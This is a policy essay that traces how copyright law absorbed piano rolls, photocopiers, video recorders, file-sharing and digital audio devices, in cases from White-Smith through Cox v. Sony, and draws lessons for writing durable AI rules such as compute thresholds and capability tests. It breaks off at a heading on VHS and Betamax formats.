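# What copyright's record with new technology teaches about writing AI rules that last

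## What makes a rule specific to a technology, and how does such a rule age?

Copyright gives authors exclusive rights over their works for a limited time, the oldest being the right to make copies. Legislators write those rights with the technology of their own day in mind. Since the nineteenth century, judges have had to consider whether existing wording covers photographs, piano rolls, broadcasts, photocopiers, video recorders, search engines and AI models. People who draft AI laws must choose words for a technology that changes faster than most of these, and copyright has one of the longest records of how such choices turn out.

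### The piano roll

A piano roll is a long strip of perforated paper. As it runs over a bar in a player piano, each hole lets air into a duct, and the air pressure makes the mechanism sound a note. In 1902 Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos, and manufacturers made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls. One way to make a roll was to mark the position of each hole from the printed score, using a ruler and a graduated scale. The Apollo Company sold rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", and the White-Smith company, which owned the copyright in the sheet music, sued.

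In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of the song it played. The question decided the case because Congress had given owners the sole right to copy and publish a musical composition. Justice Day adopted a definition from the expert testimony, that a copy of a musical composition is "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". The weight of the evidence was that even the people who made rolls could not read them as music. Day found support in the statute's requirements that owners deposit two copies with the Librarian of Congress and that infringers forfeit every sheet. Lower courts and an English court had already ruled the same way, and Congress had since amended the law without objecting. Day also worried that a broader reading would make music boxes infringements, even though they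 were familiar when Congress passed the acts. He conceded that roll makers might be using music without paying for it, and left that problem to Congress.

Justice Holmes concurred in the result because of the earlier decisions, but he thought it gave copyright too little scope. He wrote that, on principle, "anything that mechanically reproduces that collocation of sounds" ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should widen the statute if it was too narrow.

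Congress acted about a year later, in *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909). The House Committee on Patents explained in *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909) that it had first meant to give composers full control over mechanical reproduction, but changed its mind after the hearings. One leading manufacturer had made contracts with more than 80 music publishers, and the committee feared a "mechanical-music trust". So Congress let composers refuse all mechanical reproduction of a song, but once a composer had allowed one manufacturer to use it, any other could do so for a royalty of two cents a roll or disc. The new right covered only music that came out after the act took effect, so manufacturers could still reproduce "Kentucky Babe", from 1897, without permission, as the Court had ruled.

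The committee left the word "copy" unchanged because it thought it safer to keep phrasing that courts had interpreted so often. That also preserved the Supreme Court's reading. Congress did not define copies to include objects that people can read only "with the aid of a machine or device" until the Copyright Act of 1976. In the meantime, the question arose again with computer code. As *Music tells us of things we have not seen* points out, programmers also punched code on paper, and people also struggled to read it unaided.

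### When to settle the content of a law

A drafter can write a *rule*, such as a speed limit, which fixes the law's content before anyone acts, or a *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, which leaves judges to work out the content case by case. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice as a question of cost. A lawmaker who wants a list of banned pollutants must first pay for studies of which substances are dangerous. A lawmaker who only forbids "hazardous" releases saves that money, but every factory and court then has to find out what the word means.

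Suppose a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard, and each application of the standard costs *A* more than an application of the rule, counting the time and advice of people who only want to know what they may do. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications passes *W*/*A*. If the studies needed to write the rule cost an extra $1 million and the rule saves $200 each time somebody consults it, it becomes cheaper after 5,000 uses. Kaplow's example, in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), is the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. Thousands of small shops do it in much the same way and none can afford its own study, so the lawmaker should spell out the permitted methods. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, most of the situations a rule might cover will never arise, so a standard is better value.

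How often people engage in the conduct matters here, and that can be very often even if hardly anyone goes to court over it. Kaplow adds that, beyond the savings, people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to comply. He also disputes that standards are always more nuanced than rules. A tax code is full of fine distinctions, while a jury with an open-ended question and a small sum at stake will look at only a few facts. The difference between rules and standards also shrinks over time, because each precedent turns part of a standard into a rule.

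A million or more piano rolls a year each raised the same question about payment. That is close to Kaplow's ideal case for a rule, and Congress chose a fixed royalty. But a rule's value depends on how many times it applies before it needs rewriting, and for a fast-changing machine that may not be many. Kaplow grants that the prospect of change makes a rule less valuable, but he replies that guidance is useful in the interim and that legislators and agencies revise tax and environmental rules all the time. His reply holds only where someone actually revises the rules.

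### What the words refer to

A drafter can write a *technology-specific* provision, which names a particular device, format, method or technical quantity, or a *technology-neutral* one, which names a function, purpose or effect, whatever device produces it. The British Parliament wrote a specific provision in 1906 when it excluded "perforated musical rolls" from its definition of pirated copies. German legislators were even more specific in 1901. They allowed the sale of discs, cylinders and strips for playing music unless the machine varied loudness, tempo and the length of notes as a human player would. The House committee understood this exception to cover one type of player piano, the Metrostyle, but not phonographs. Canada's neutral provision gives the copyright owner the right to reproduce a work "in any material form whatever", and Carys Craig notes in *Technological Neutrality* that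 it has been substantially unchanged since 1921.

Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, uses car brakes to show that technological neutrality comes in degrees. A legislature can require anti-lock brakes, or it can leave the type of brake open and require that a car stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. The second rule still disadvantages a car that brakes badly but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, so the legislature might forbid harmful collisions instead, and it could continue to still more general rules.

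The wet-road requirement doesn't favor any type of brake, but it is still a rule with numbers fixed in advance. Neutral wording is not the same as open-ended wording, although people often confuse the two. The examples below are partly real and partly invented.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-specific** | Perforated music rolls are not pirated copies | Player-piano makers must pay composers a reasonable royalty |
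| **Technology-neutral** | A car must stop within a set distance on a wet road | Drivers must take reasonable care |

Congress's 1909 phrase, "parts of instruments serving to reproduce mechanically the musical work", is only partly specific to a technology. It names a method but no machine, so it covered phonograph discs as well as piano rolls.

How specific a provision is also depends on who reads it. The word "copy" names no device, but it became specific to paper when the Court limited it to what a person can see and read. About 24 years earlier, in a case about a photograph, the Court had read the word "writings" in the Constitution broadly enough to include photography, which did not exist when the framers chose the word. Scholars disagree about how far neutral drafting can keep a law current. They also disagree about the alternative, writing rules for specific technologies, which Gregory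 Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, dismisses as "bespoke but brittle rules".

Specific provisions usually rely on a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is meant to address. Readable notation served as a proxy in the piano-roll case, whether or not the Court saw it that way. While sheet music was publishers' main product, anyone who profited from a composer's tune was probably printing it, and a judge could easily check for printing. The player piano let companies profit from a tune without printing it in readable notation, so the law became *under-inclusive*, meaning that it missed cases of the kind it was meant for. Day's fear about music boxes was that the law would be *over-inclusive*, meaning that it would catch cases its makers had no reason to catch.

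### Four ways to age

Bennett Moses sorts the trouble that new technology makes for existing law, and her sorting yields four ways in which a provision can age.

A rule can become unclear as technology changes. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so a law that gave custody to "the mother" was clear. Now the word can refer to two women. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children, the appeals court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court decided that the embryos were neither persons nor property.

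A rule specific to a technology can miss new cases, as happened with piano rolls. It also happened in the law of evidence, where courts admitted business records only if they were the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers overwrite their entries as they go, so good records no longer qualified, and many judges interpreted the rule loosely to admit them.

A provision can also apply to cases that are harmless or that it doesn't suit. Bennett Moses imagines silent, soft "bubble cars", which a ban on vehicles in the park would exclude for no good reason. A real example is the old duty of carriers to deliver goods to the customer's own premises, which made sense for carts but not for railways.

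Finally, a rule's subject can disappear. Lawyers developed the "mailbox rule" for people who dealt by letter. Under it, acceptance of a contract offer takes effect when posted, which matters little when messages arrive at once. Sometimes the subject survives and only the reason for the law disappears. Some American states protected the open range by barring farmers from claiming for damage by stray cattle unless they had put up a proper fence, which few could afford. Then barbed wire made fencing cheap, and the statutes no longer kept the range open.

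A rule about a technology that people no longer use is easy to overlook because it produces no lawsuits. It does damage only when people cause the same harm in a new way that its wording doesn't cover.

Every law fits its purpose imperfectly from the start, often deliberately, since a crude rule is easier to apply. Bennett Moses argues that the misfit caused by new technology is different in kind, because a careful drafter can say whether "vehicle" includes bicycles but cannot address a machine that nobody has thought of. Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard disagree in *Structuring Techlaw*. They see nothing special about new technologies, because any technology can unsettle the law as its uses and social circumstances change. The distinction is still useful to drafters, because better wording fixes the faults they can foresee, while the rest require someone with the power to change the words later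 or read them generously.

### The copyright terms

Modern US copyright is a bundle of rights. The two that matter most for the machines that followed the piano roll are the right to make copies and the right to perform the work in public, which covers concerts and broadcasts but not singing at home. A machine may do one without the other. For example, a loudspeaker in a hall performs a song without copying it.

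A *compulsory licence*, like the one of 1909, lets anyone use a work without the owner's consent if they pay the owner a set fee.

*Fair use* permits some copying without either consent or payment. American judges developed it over more than a century before Congress wrote it into the 1976 act. A court weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
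- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value

Congress did not assign weights to the four fair use factors or set a number of words or minutes that is always safe to copy. Fair use is therefore a standard in Kaplow's sense, and it is technology-neutral because none of the factors mentions a device.

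### The AI terms

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model, usually written as a power of ten, such as 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. A *compute threshold* is a level of training compute above which legal duties apply. Lawmakers have used such thresholds to pick out *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Training compute serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. There is no settled way to count it. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase on general data, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower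 data) and the generation of synthetic data.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which usually takes far less compute than the original training. The developer cannot recall these copies, and need not publish the training data or code.

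A *capability test* measures what a model can do, and a law may use the result to decide which duties apply. Developers of 2023 models reported scores on multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects and on school exams such as the SAT. Tests are necessary because compute predicts abilities only roughly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, then scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking. Lawmakers worry about other abilities, such as helping an amateur make a chemical weapon. A test for that measures the danger much more directly than a count of operations, but it is still a proxy because examiners have to use questions and exercises instead of a real attempt.

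## How did courts fit photocopiers and video recorders into the law?

In 1908 the Supreme Court had defined a copy as a written record that people can read. Piano rolls did not fit that definition, but photocopies of printed pages did. A judge who applied the word "copy" literally would have had to call any scholar with a drawer of photocopied articles an infringer. The video recorder raised another problem, because the film studios wanted to hold the manufacturer responsible for what its customers taped.

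### The medical libraries

The test case on photocopying, *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973), concerned two federal libraries in Bethesda, Maryland. The library of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research organisation, copied journal articles for NIH scientists. In 1970 it filled 85,744 requests, totalling about 930,000 pages, and budgeted $86,000 for photocopying, slightly more than it spent on journals. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) sent other libraries photocopies instead of lending them the journals. In 1968 it supplied about 120,000 articles free, and recipients could keep the copies. About 12 percent of its requests came from private or commercial organisations, mainly drug companies.

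Both libraries normally limited each request to one copy of one article of up to about 50 pages. The NLM also refused to copy articles less than five years old from 104 widely available journals, except when a government library asked. Chief Judge Cowen, who dissented, was unimpressed by these limits. The NLM would copy the same article for the same person on consecutive days, and he saw little difference for a publisher between ten copies to one reader and one copy to each of ten readers.

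Williams & Wilkins, a Baltimore company with 37 medical journals, sued the government over the photocopying of eight articles. It wanted to collect a royalty, not stop the copying. The National Library of Medicine checked its copying for about 90 days and found that, at two cents a page, it would have owed the company $250 to $300. The library's director called this a "surprisingly small sum", although the bookkeeping might have cost more than the royalty. The trial judge ruled for the publisher. In 1973 the US Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, overruled him by four votes to three.

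The 1909 act gave copyright owners the sole right to "print, reprint, publish, copy, and vend" their work. The majority accepted that photocopying is copying in the dictionary sense, but did not decide the case on that definition. Courts already allowed some copying as fair use, and nobody seriously questioned that a scholar could write out a whole article by hand or have a secretary type it. Before 1909 Congress had used "print", "reprint" and "publish" for books and "copy" for things like photographs and paintings. In the 1909 act Congress combined the verbs without explaining whether anything had changed. The judges did not exclude journals from the word "copy", but they saw "a solid doubt" about how far it reached. They also gave some weight to the practices of Herbert Putnam, the Librarian of Congress who had sponsored the act. He let readers photograph copyrighted articles while the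 bill was before Congress, and by 1913 he was selling them photostats.

The trial judge read the statutes more simply. He thought that in each one Congress had tried to name the means of duplication of its day, and that its aim throughout was to forbid unauthorised duplication. Cowen called this a fair statement. On that view, the ban also covers duplication by a new machine, much as Holmes had thought about the piano roll.

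The majority found the meaning of the word unclear, so it decided the case on fair use. It discussed eight considerations and relied most on the lack of proof that the publisher had lost anything. The publisher's chairman relied on "general business common sense" to argue that it had. The government showed that subscriptions to one of the four journals, *Medicine*, rose from about 2,800 in 1959 to about 5,400 in 1969, and that the other three had grown as well. The judges thought that researchers without photocopies would take notes, wait for the library's copy or simply read less. The majority also rejected the argument about lost royalties, because the publisher could lose royalties only if it had a right to charge them, which it still had to prove.

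I would not rely heavily on the figures, and Cowen did not either. Growing sales do not show what sales would have been without the copying. Each journal earned only from under $1,000 to about $15,000 a year, so a few lost subscriptions could matter. But neither side had a careful study, so the outcome depended on who had to prove the harm.

Libraries had been photographing articles since the start of the century. In 1935 a publishers' association and a committee representing libraries made a "gentlemen's agreement" that allowed a single copy in place of a loan or a handwritten transcript. From about 1960, copying became cheaper and faster. By 1966 the federal government had about 55,000 copying machines. Its General Services Administration was telling managers in a handbook that they could not copy copyrighted material without permission, while the department that ran the medical libraries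 told its librarians that they could make single copies for research. Cowen quoted a 1968 study from the University of California, Los Angeles, which observed that few people copy by hand but millions find machine copying convenient. The old tolerance had depended on the slowness of handwriting, which kept the number of copies down without a written limit. Once machines removed that labour, somebody had to set a limit.

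A court was badly placed to do that. The majority said it had no power under the 1909 act to order a compulsory licence, or to make fairness depend on whether the publisher offered reasonable terms, which left it a choice of "thumb's up or thumb's down". It allowed the copying until Congress acted, and hoped that its decision would be only a "holding operation". It did not say which of its eight considerations were essential, and it expressed no view on computer print-outs, so other libraries had little guidance. The two libraries made about 200,000 copies a year, nearly all raising the same question. Kaplow would expect a rule to be worth writing in such a case, but only Congress could write it.

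The Supreme Court gave no more guidance. In *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* (1975), Justice Blackmun took no part and the other eight justices split evenly, which left the lower court's judgment standing. The justices published no reasons.

### What Congress wrote in 1976

Congress was well into a twelve-year effort to replace the 1909 act, and photocopying was one of the hardest subjects it had to address. In the Copyright Act of 1976, Congress split the photocopying problem into parts and drafted each differently.

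The rights are technology-neutral. The owner has the sole right to reproduce a work "in copies", which are material objects in which somebody has fixed the work by any method "now known or later developed". That definition and the words about the aid of a machine ended the piano-roll problem. The House committee said it wanted to remove the artificial distinctions that came from the piano-roll case. Since then, a defendant with a tape or a disk has rarely been able to argue that it is not a copy. Because the drafters made the right broad enough to cover nearly everything, the exceptions became more important.

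The main exception was fair use. In a 1967 passage that the Court of Claims later quoted, the House committee had expressed "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute", especially while technology was changing. So section 107 lists the four factors and some typical purposes, such as teaching, scholarship and research, and leaves the rest to judges. It mentions reproduction in copies, which settled that photocopying can be fair. But Congress did not say when it is, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel explained in *Whether and Under What Circumstances Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials* (1999). Government lawyers therefore still had to work from the 1973 ruling, which remained binding in the court that hears appeals in copyright claims against the United States.

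Librarians could not practically weigh the four fair use factors for every copying request, so Congress gave them a specific rule in section 108. A library that is open to the public or to outside researchers may make a single copy of one article for a reader, without commercial advantage. The copy must become the reader's property, the library must have no notice that the reader wants it for anything but study or research, and it must display a copyright warning. The rule covers "isolated and unrelated" copying but excludes systematic copying. Copying between libraries is plainly systematic when one library requests articles from another all year, but Congress allowed it as long as the receiving library did not take so many copies that they substituted for a subscription.

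CONTU, a commission Congress had set up to study new uses of copyrighted works, helped librarians, publishers and authors agree on a limit. In one calendar year, a library could request up to five copies of articles published in a given journal within the past five years. The limit applied to the requesting library, so a large supplier like the National Library of Medicine could keep filling requests. The negotiators did not decide how many copies of older articles a library could request.

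The arrangement sensibly puts the purpose, protecting subscriptions, in the statute and the number in guidelines, which the congressional negotiators printed in their report and described as not binding in every case. The number is a crude proxy for a lost subscription, since a sixth request does not mean that a library ought to subscribe, but a librarian can apply it without a lawyer. Congress also required the head of the Copyright Office to report every five years on whether the section was striking the right balance, but repealed that requirement in 1992. Section 108 leaves fair use untouched, so a library that exceeds the guidelines can still argue that its copying was fair.

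### Photocopying at Texaco

Section 108 didn't help most corporate offices, which had to rely on fair use alone. In 1985 six publishers sued Texaco, whose 400 to 500 research scientists photocopied journal articles. To avoid searching every scientist's files, the two sides agreed to examine one scientist chosen at random, a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering. The publishers picked eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* that he had copied whole, or had others copy for him. He had used only three of them and kept the rest on file in case he needed them.

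In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1994), a federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, agreed with the trial judge that this was not fair use. The case differed from the medical libraries' in two ways. Texaco was doing research for profit, while the NIH and the NLM were public bodies with no commercial aim. Publishers also now had a way to collect photocopying fees, through the Copyright Clearance Center, a non-profit body that publishers, authors and users had founded in 1977. Patry (1995), in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*, explains that a company could report each copy and pay a fee set by the publisher, or buy an annual licence and report nothing. By the end of 1989 the centre had taken in about $27 million. Texaco used the pay-per-copy service but reported so few copies that the publishers suspected it of paying for only a fraction of them. Patry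 had represented the publishers early in the case, so his scorn for Texaco's arguments should carry less weight.

On the fourth fair use factor, market effect, the majority found only weak evidence of lost subscriptions. It decided the factor against Texaco because of the fees the company would otherwise have paid through the clearance centre, reasoning that copying without paying is less fair when there is a ready way to pay.

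The Court of Claims had rejected nearly the same argument as circular in 1973, and Judge Jacobs repeated the objection in his dissent in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc*. A market in photocopying licences will develop only if courts hold that people need licences, and under this factor they need licences only if there is a market to harm. The majority tried to avoid this circularity by counting only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Jacobs accepted that test but thought the clearance centre failed it. Only about 30 percent of the journals that companies like Texaco subscribed to were in the scheme, so no licence could assure a scientist that copying a particular article was legal. He saw photocopying as note-taking with a better tool, and wrote that a reasonable and customary practice does not become unfair because the publisher has found a way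 to charge extra for it.

I find Jacobs persuasive on the logic, but the majority also had a practical point. In 1973 a ruling for the publisher might have left libraries with no workable way to pay, while in 1994 a company could write one cheque. The House committee had urged publishers and libraries to build such a payment system in 1967. The solution therefore came mostly from the copyright industry, and judges recognised it without any amendment to the statute. Texaco settled in 1995, while its request for a Supreme Court hearing was pending. The weakness of this sort of standard is that it changes with what people do, including people who are only being cautious. In 1999 the Office of Legal Counsel warned federal agencies against buying licences for copying that was already fair, since a custom of paying might persuade a court that not paying was unfair.

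### The Betamax

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a recorder that let people tape television programmes at home. They sought damages and an order against sales of the machine, but nothing from the people who did the taping. The US Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for infringement by somebody else. Judges had developed that liability themselves, called *contributory infringement*, for people who knowingly help with or bring about an infringement. They had not applied it to the makers of a machine sold to millions of strangers.

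Both sides surveyed several hundred Betamax owners. Both surveys found that most people mainly taped programmes they could not watch at the time of broadcast and watched them later, a practice called time-shifting. Many owners had also built up libraries of tapes. In Sony's survey, more than 80 percent watched at least as much ordinary television as before. About 7 percent of recording was of sport, and representatives of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they did not object to it. Fred Rogers, who made a well-known children's programme, did not object either and was glad if families could watch it at a convenient hour. The studios conceded that they had not yet suffered any harm, but predicted that taping would distort audience figures and cut the value of reruns. The trial court ruled for Sony in 1979, and an appeals court reversed the ruling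 in 1981.

The Supreme Court heard *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) twice before deciding it for Sony by five votes to four. Justice Stevens took his test from patent law, which does address the sale of things that other people use to infringe. Under the patent statute, a company that sells a part made specially for an infringing machine is liable, but one that sells an ordinary article of commerce with other substantial uses is not. Otherwise the owner of a patent on one machine could control the trade in nuts and bolts. Stevens reasoned that the studios were asking for a similar extension, from control over films to control over recorders. So selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the product is widely used for legitimate purposes or, in the words of the Court's official summary, is "merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

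Stevens then gave two reasons why the Betamax passed. First, many copyright owners, like the sports leagues and Rogers, were content for viewers to tape their programmes, and the studios had no right to speak for them. Second, even taping the studios' own programmes without permission was fair use if the purpose was to watch them later. Such taping was private and noncommercial, the viewers could have watched the programmes free anyway, and the trial judge had found the predicted harm too speculative. In a footnote, Stevens defended uses that produce nothing new, such as a hospital patient recording programmes he would otherwise miss. The majority said nothing definite about people who built libraries of tapes.

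Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought fair use was for people who use a work to make something of their own, such as critics and scholars. He thought someone who merely watches a copy should get it only if there is no risk to the owner's market. He also objected to the majority's test for the machine, and would have sent the case back for the trial court to find out how much of the actual recording was infringing.

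That disagreement mattered more later than it did for television. The majority's test depends on the product as sold, so a manufacturer can work out whether it passes before selling anything and does not have to police its customers. The test names no device or format. But it protects a product with enough lawful uses even if most buyers infringe, and Stevens declined to say how much use counts as substantial. The Court reinterpreted contributory liability by borrowing from patent law. Congress let the ruling stand, though it later wrote copy-control rules for some kinds of recorder.

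### Napster and Grokster

Sony had no contact with a Betamax once somebody bought it, whereas Napster, a music-sharing service that opened in 1999, had continuing contact with its users. Songs travelled directly between users' computers, but people found them by searching an index on Napster's servers, which listed the files that other users had available.

Record companies sued, and in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Napster was probably liable and that its users were not making fair use. Unlike Betamax owners, who kept their tapes at home, Napster users offered their files to everyone on the network. Following *Sony*, the court accepted that it could not infer guilty knowledge merely because a system can be used to infringe, and it criticised the trial judge for considering only the system's current uses and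 not its potential ones. But the record companies had told Napster about more than 12,000 specific files, and Napster could have blocked the people who supplied them. On this reading, *Sony* protects a company from blame for the design of its product, but not if the company knows about particular infringements, can stop them and does nothing.

Grokster and StreamCast then gave away software that let computers search one another without a central index, so the companies had no list on which to look up or remove an infringing song. Whatever they intended, the software worked as a *design-around*, a product built to fall just outside the words of a rule, in this case the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Napster. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Grokster and StreamCast because they had no central index. A statistician working for the film and record companies estimated that nearly 90 percent of the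 files available on one of the networks were copyrighted works.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling without changing the *Sony* test. It added a separate ground of liability, also borrowed from patent law. A company is liable if it "distributes a device with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object by clear expression or other affirmative steps. Ballotpedia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* quotes those words from a later case. There was plenty of evidence that the companies had this object. They had courted former Napster users, made their money from advertising that grew with use, and never tried to build a filter. Justice Souter added that the lack of a filter would not be enough by itself to create liability for a product with substantial lawful uses.

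The justices could not agree on how *Sony* applied to the software. Three of them, in an opinion by Justice Ginsburg, thought there was too little evidence of lawful use to protect it. Three others, in an opinion by Justice Breyer, thought it was enough that about 10 percent of the files were not infringing, since only about 9 percent of Betamax recording had been of programmes whose owners clearly consented. So 21 years after the Court set the test, these six justices were evenly split on the meaning of "substantial", and the Court avoided the question by looking at the seller's intentions.

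A rule based on intent is harder to design around than one based on an index, because engineers can remove an index, but a company that wants infringing customers usually has to seek them out. However, intent is harder to prove against a company whose managers are careful about what they write down.

### Cox and the internet connection

The Napster ruling rested on knowledge and the Grokster ruling on intent, so it was unclear whether a company was liable if it knew which customers infringed but had never encouraged them. Internet providers were in that position. Sony Music and other record companies sued Cox Communications, a large American provider, citing more than 163,000 infringement notices that a monitoring company had sent Cox. They argued, as the law firm Harness IP recounts in *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), that Cox kept repeat infringers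 online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded $1 billion. The appeals court threw out one of the two grounds of liability and ordered a new calculation of damages, but it upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its customers' infringement.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that too, and all nine justices agreed that Cox should win. A provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, in *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, the majority read *Sony* and *Grokster* together as requiring that the provider intend its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively induced infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. Cox had not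 encouraged infringement. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* summarises the Court as holding that internet service was not designed for infringement, because it has so many lawful uses.

The majority had taken a test for a recorder, which Sony did not control after the sale, and applied it to a service that the company runs every day and can switch off for individual customers. This is hard to reconcile with the Napster case, where the company was liable because it knew about particular files and failed to block them. A service like Napster might still lose today, but on the different ground that it was tailored to infringement. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the outcome, wanted to keep a broader test, under which a company can be liable for contributing materially to infringement it knows about. AIPLA's *Supreme Court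 Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) supports her position, which is unsurprising because AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had filed a brief arguing the same.

In 1998 Congress gave internet companies a *safe harbour*, a protection from liability for those who meet listed conditions, including a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Much of the incentive to keep such a policy came from the risk of being liable without it. After *Cox*, a provider that never encouraged infringement runs much less risk, because judges have narrowed the judge-made liability rules that were in place when Congress wrote the safe harbour. Record companies can still sue subscribers one at a time, or ask Congress to add to the statute the duty that the Court declined to find there.

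## What happened to the devices, formats and numbers written into copyright law?

Judges could fit photocopiers and video recorders into copyright law because words like "copy" and "fair" are open to interpretation. A price of two cents or a limit of six loudspeakers leaves little to interpret, so Congress usually has to fix such a provision when it goes wrong. Congress left the numerical limit on library photocopying to guidelines outside the statute, but elsewhere it wrote devices, formats and numbers into the law.

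### Two cents a song

The compulsory licence of 1909 gave manufacturers certainty at once. After a composer had let one of them record a song, the others could record it too, without working out a reasonable royalty or asking a publisher's permission. Because Congress had not named a particular machine, record companies could later use the same licence for tapes.

The two-cent fee lasted less well than the law's wording. Congress left it unchanged until the 1976 act took effect on 1 January 1978. By the usual estimates, US consumer prices more than doubled between 1909 and 1920, so the fee lost over half its value in eleven years. Falling prices in the early 1930s restored part of that value. But by the end of 1977, inflation averaging only about 3 percent a year had raised prices to about seven times their 1909 level, and a composer needed about 14 cents to buy what two cents had once bought.

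Composers could not negotiate a higher fee, because a manufacturer who was entitled to pay two cents had no reason to pay more. In the 1976 act Congress raised the fee to 2.75 cents, or half a cent a minute for longer songs, and gave a new tribunal the job of changing it later. The new fee was about a fifth of the amount needed to make up for inflation.

In 1909 Congress also decided that playing a song on a coin-operated machine did not count as a public performance for profit unless the place charged admission. The machines were then a novelty in penny arcades. Jukeboxes later became a large business, and their operators paid songwriters nothing for the performances until 1978.

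### The Audio Home Recording Act and the Rio

Each copy of a copy on analogue tape sounds worse than the one before. Digital recording removed that loss of quality, and in 1990 the songwriter Sammy Cahn and a group of music publishers sued Sony over its digital tape machines. The industries involved then negotiated a compromise, which Congress passed as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

Under the act, consumers could copy music for private, noncommercial use without being sued. In return, anyone who made or imported a "digital audio recording device" had to pay a royalty and build in the Serial Copy Management System. This system reads codes in a recording, and it lets people make any number of copies from an original but no further copies from those copies. Whether a machine had to comply depended on three definitions, each of which relied on the next:

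- A *digital audio recording device* is a machine for individuals whose digital recording function has the primary purpose of making digital audio copied recordings.
- A *digital audio copied recording* is a digital reproduction of a digital musical recording, made directly from it or indirectly from a transmission.
- A *digital musical recording* is an object that contains only sounds, along with any material incidental to them.

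In a footnote, the Senate committee listed the objects it had in mind. The list included compact discs, digital tapes, cassettes, long-playing records and minidiscs, but not computer hard drives.

Six years later Diamond Multimedia brought out the Rio, a portable music player that held about an hour of music. Users copied music to it by cable from a personal computer, as MP3 files compressed to about a twelfth of their original size. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the big record companies' trade group, asked a court to stop the sales because the Rio had no copy-control system and Diamond had paid no royalty. The trial judge refused, and in June 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision.

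In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) began with the definition of a digital musical recording, on which the definition of a recording device depended. The Rio copied from a hard drive. A hard drive also holds word processors and databases, so it does not contain "only sounds" and is not a digital musical recording. Copying from one therefore does not make the Rio a digital audio recording device. The computer was not a recording device either, because its primary purpose is to run programs.

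The remaining question was whether the Rio made copies "from a transmission". The RIAA argued that it did so indirectly, because somebody could tape a song from the radio, load the tape onto a computer and then move the song to the Rio. O'Scannlain replied that this reading made little sense, because the act would then restrict indirect copies of broadcasts but not direct ones.

The trial judge had worried that excluding hard drives would leave the act with little effect, because anyone could avoid it by passing a song through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true but thought Congress had created the loophole deliberately. Diamond had an affidavit in which someone who took part in the negotiations said the computer industry would have fought the bill if it had covered computers.

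The copy-control system would also have been useless in a Rio. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, and the system treats a file without codes as an original that people may copy freely. The Rio could not send its files anywhere, so it already restricted copying more than the system would have.

An earlier Senate draft had covered sounds fixed "by any method now known or later developed". Drafters often add that phrase to keep a law current, and the 1976 act's definition of copies includes it. The phrase extends a definition to new methods of recording, but it would not have made the draft cover the Rio. The draft also required the object to contain only sounds, and the drive that held the Rio's files contained other material.

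Within about six years the definition covered too few devices, and Congress never fixed it. Record companies went after file-sharing services and their users instead. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which party to the bargain one considers. The act gave home tapers new protection, and manufacturers of tape machines knew what to build. The computer industry got the exclusion it had asked for, and makers of portable players benefited from it after Diamond. The record companies had agreed to a law about dedicated music recorders, but within a few years most people were copying music on general-purpose computers.

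### VHS, Beta and 8mm

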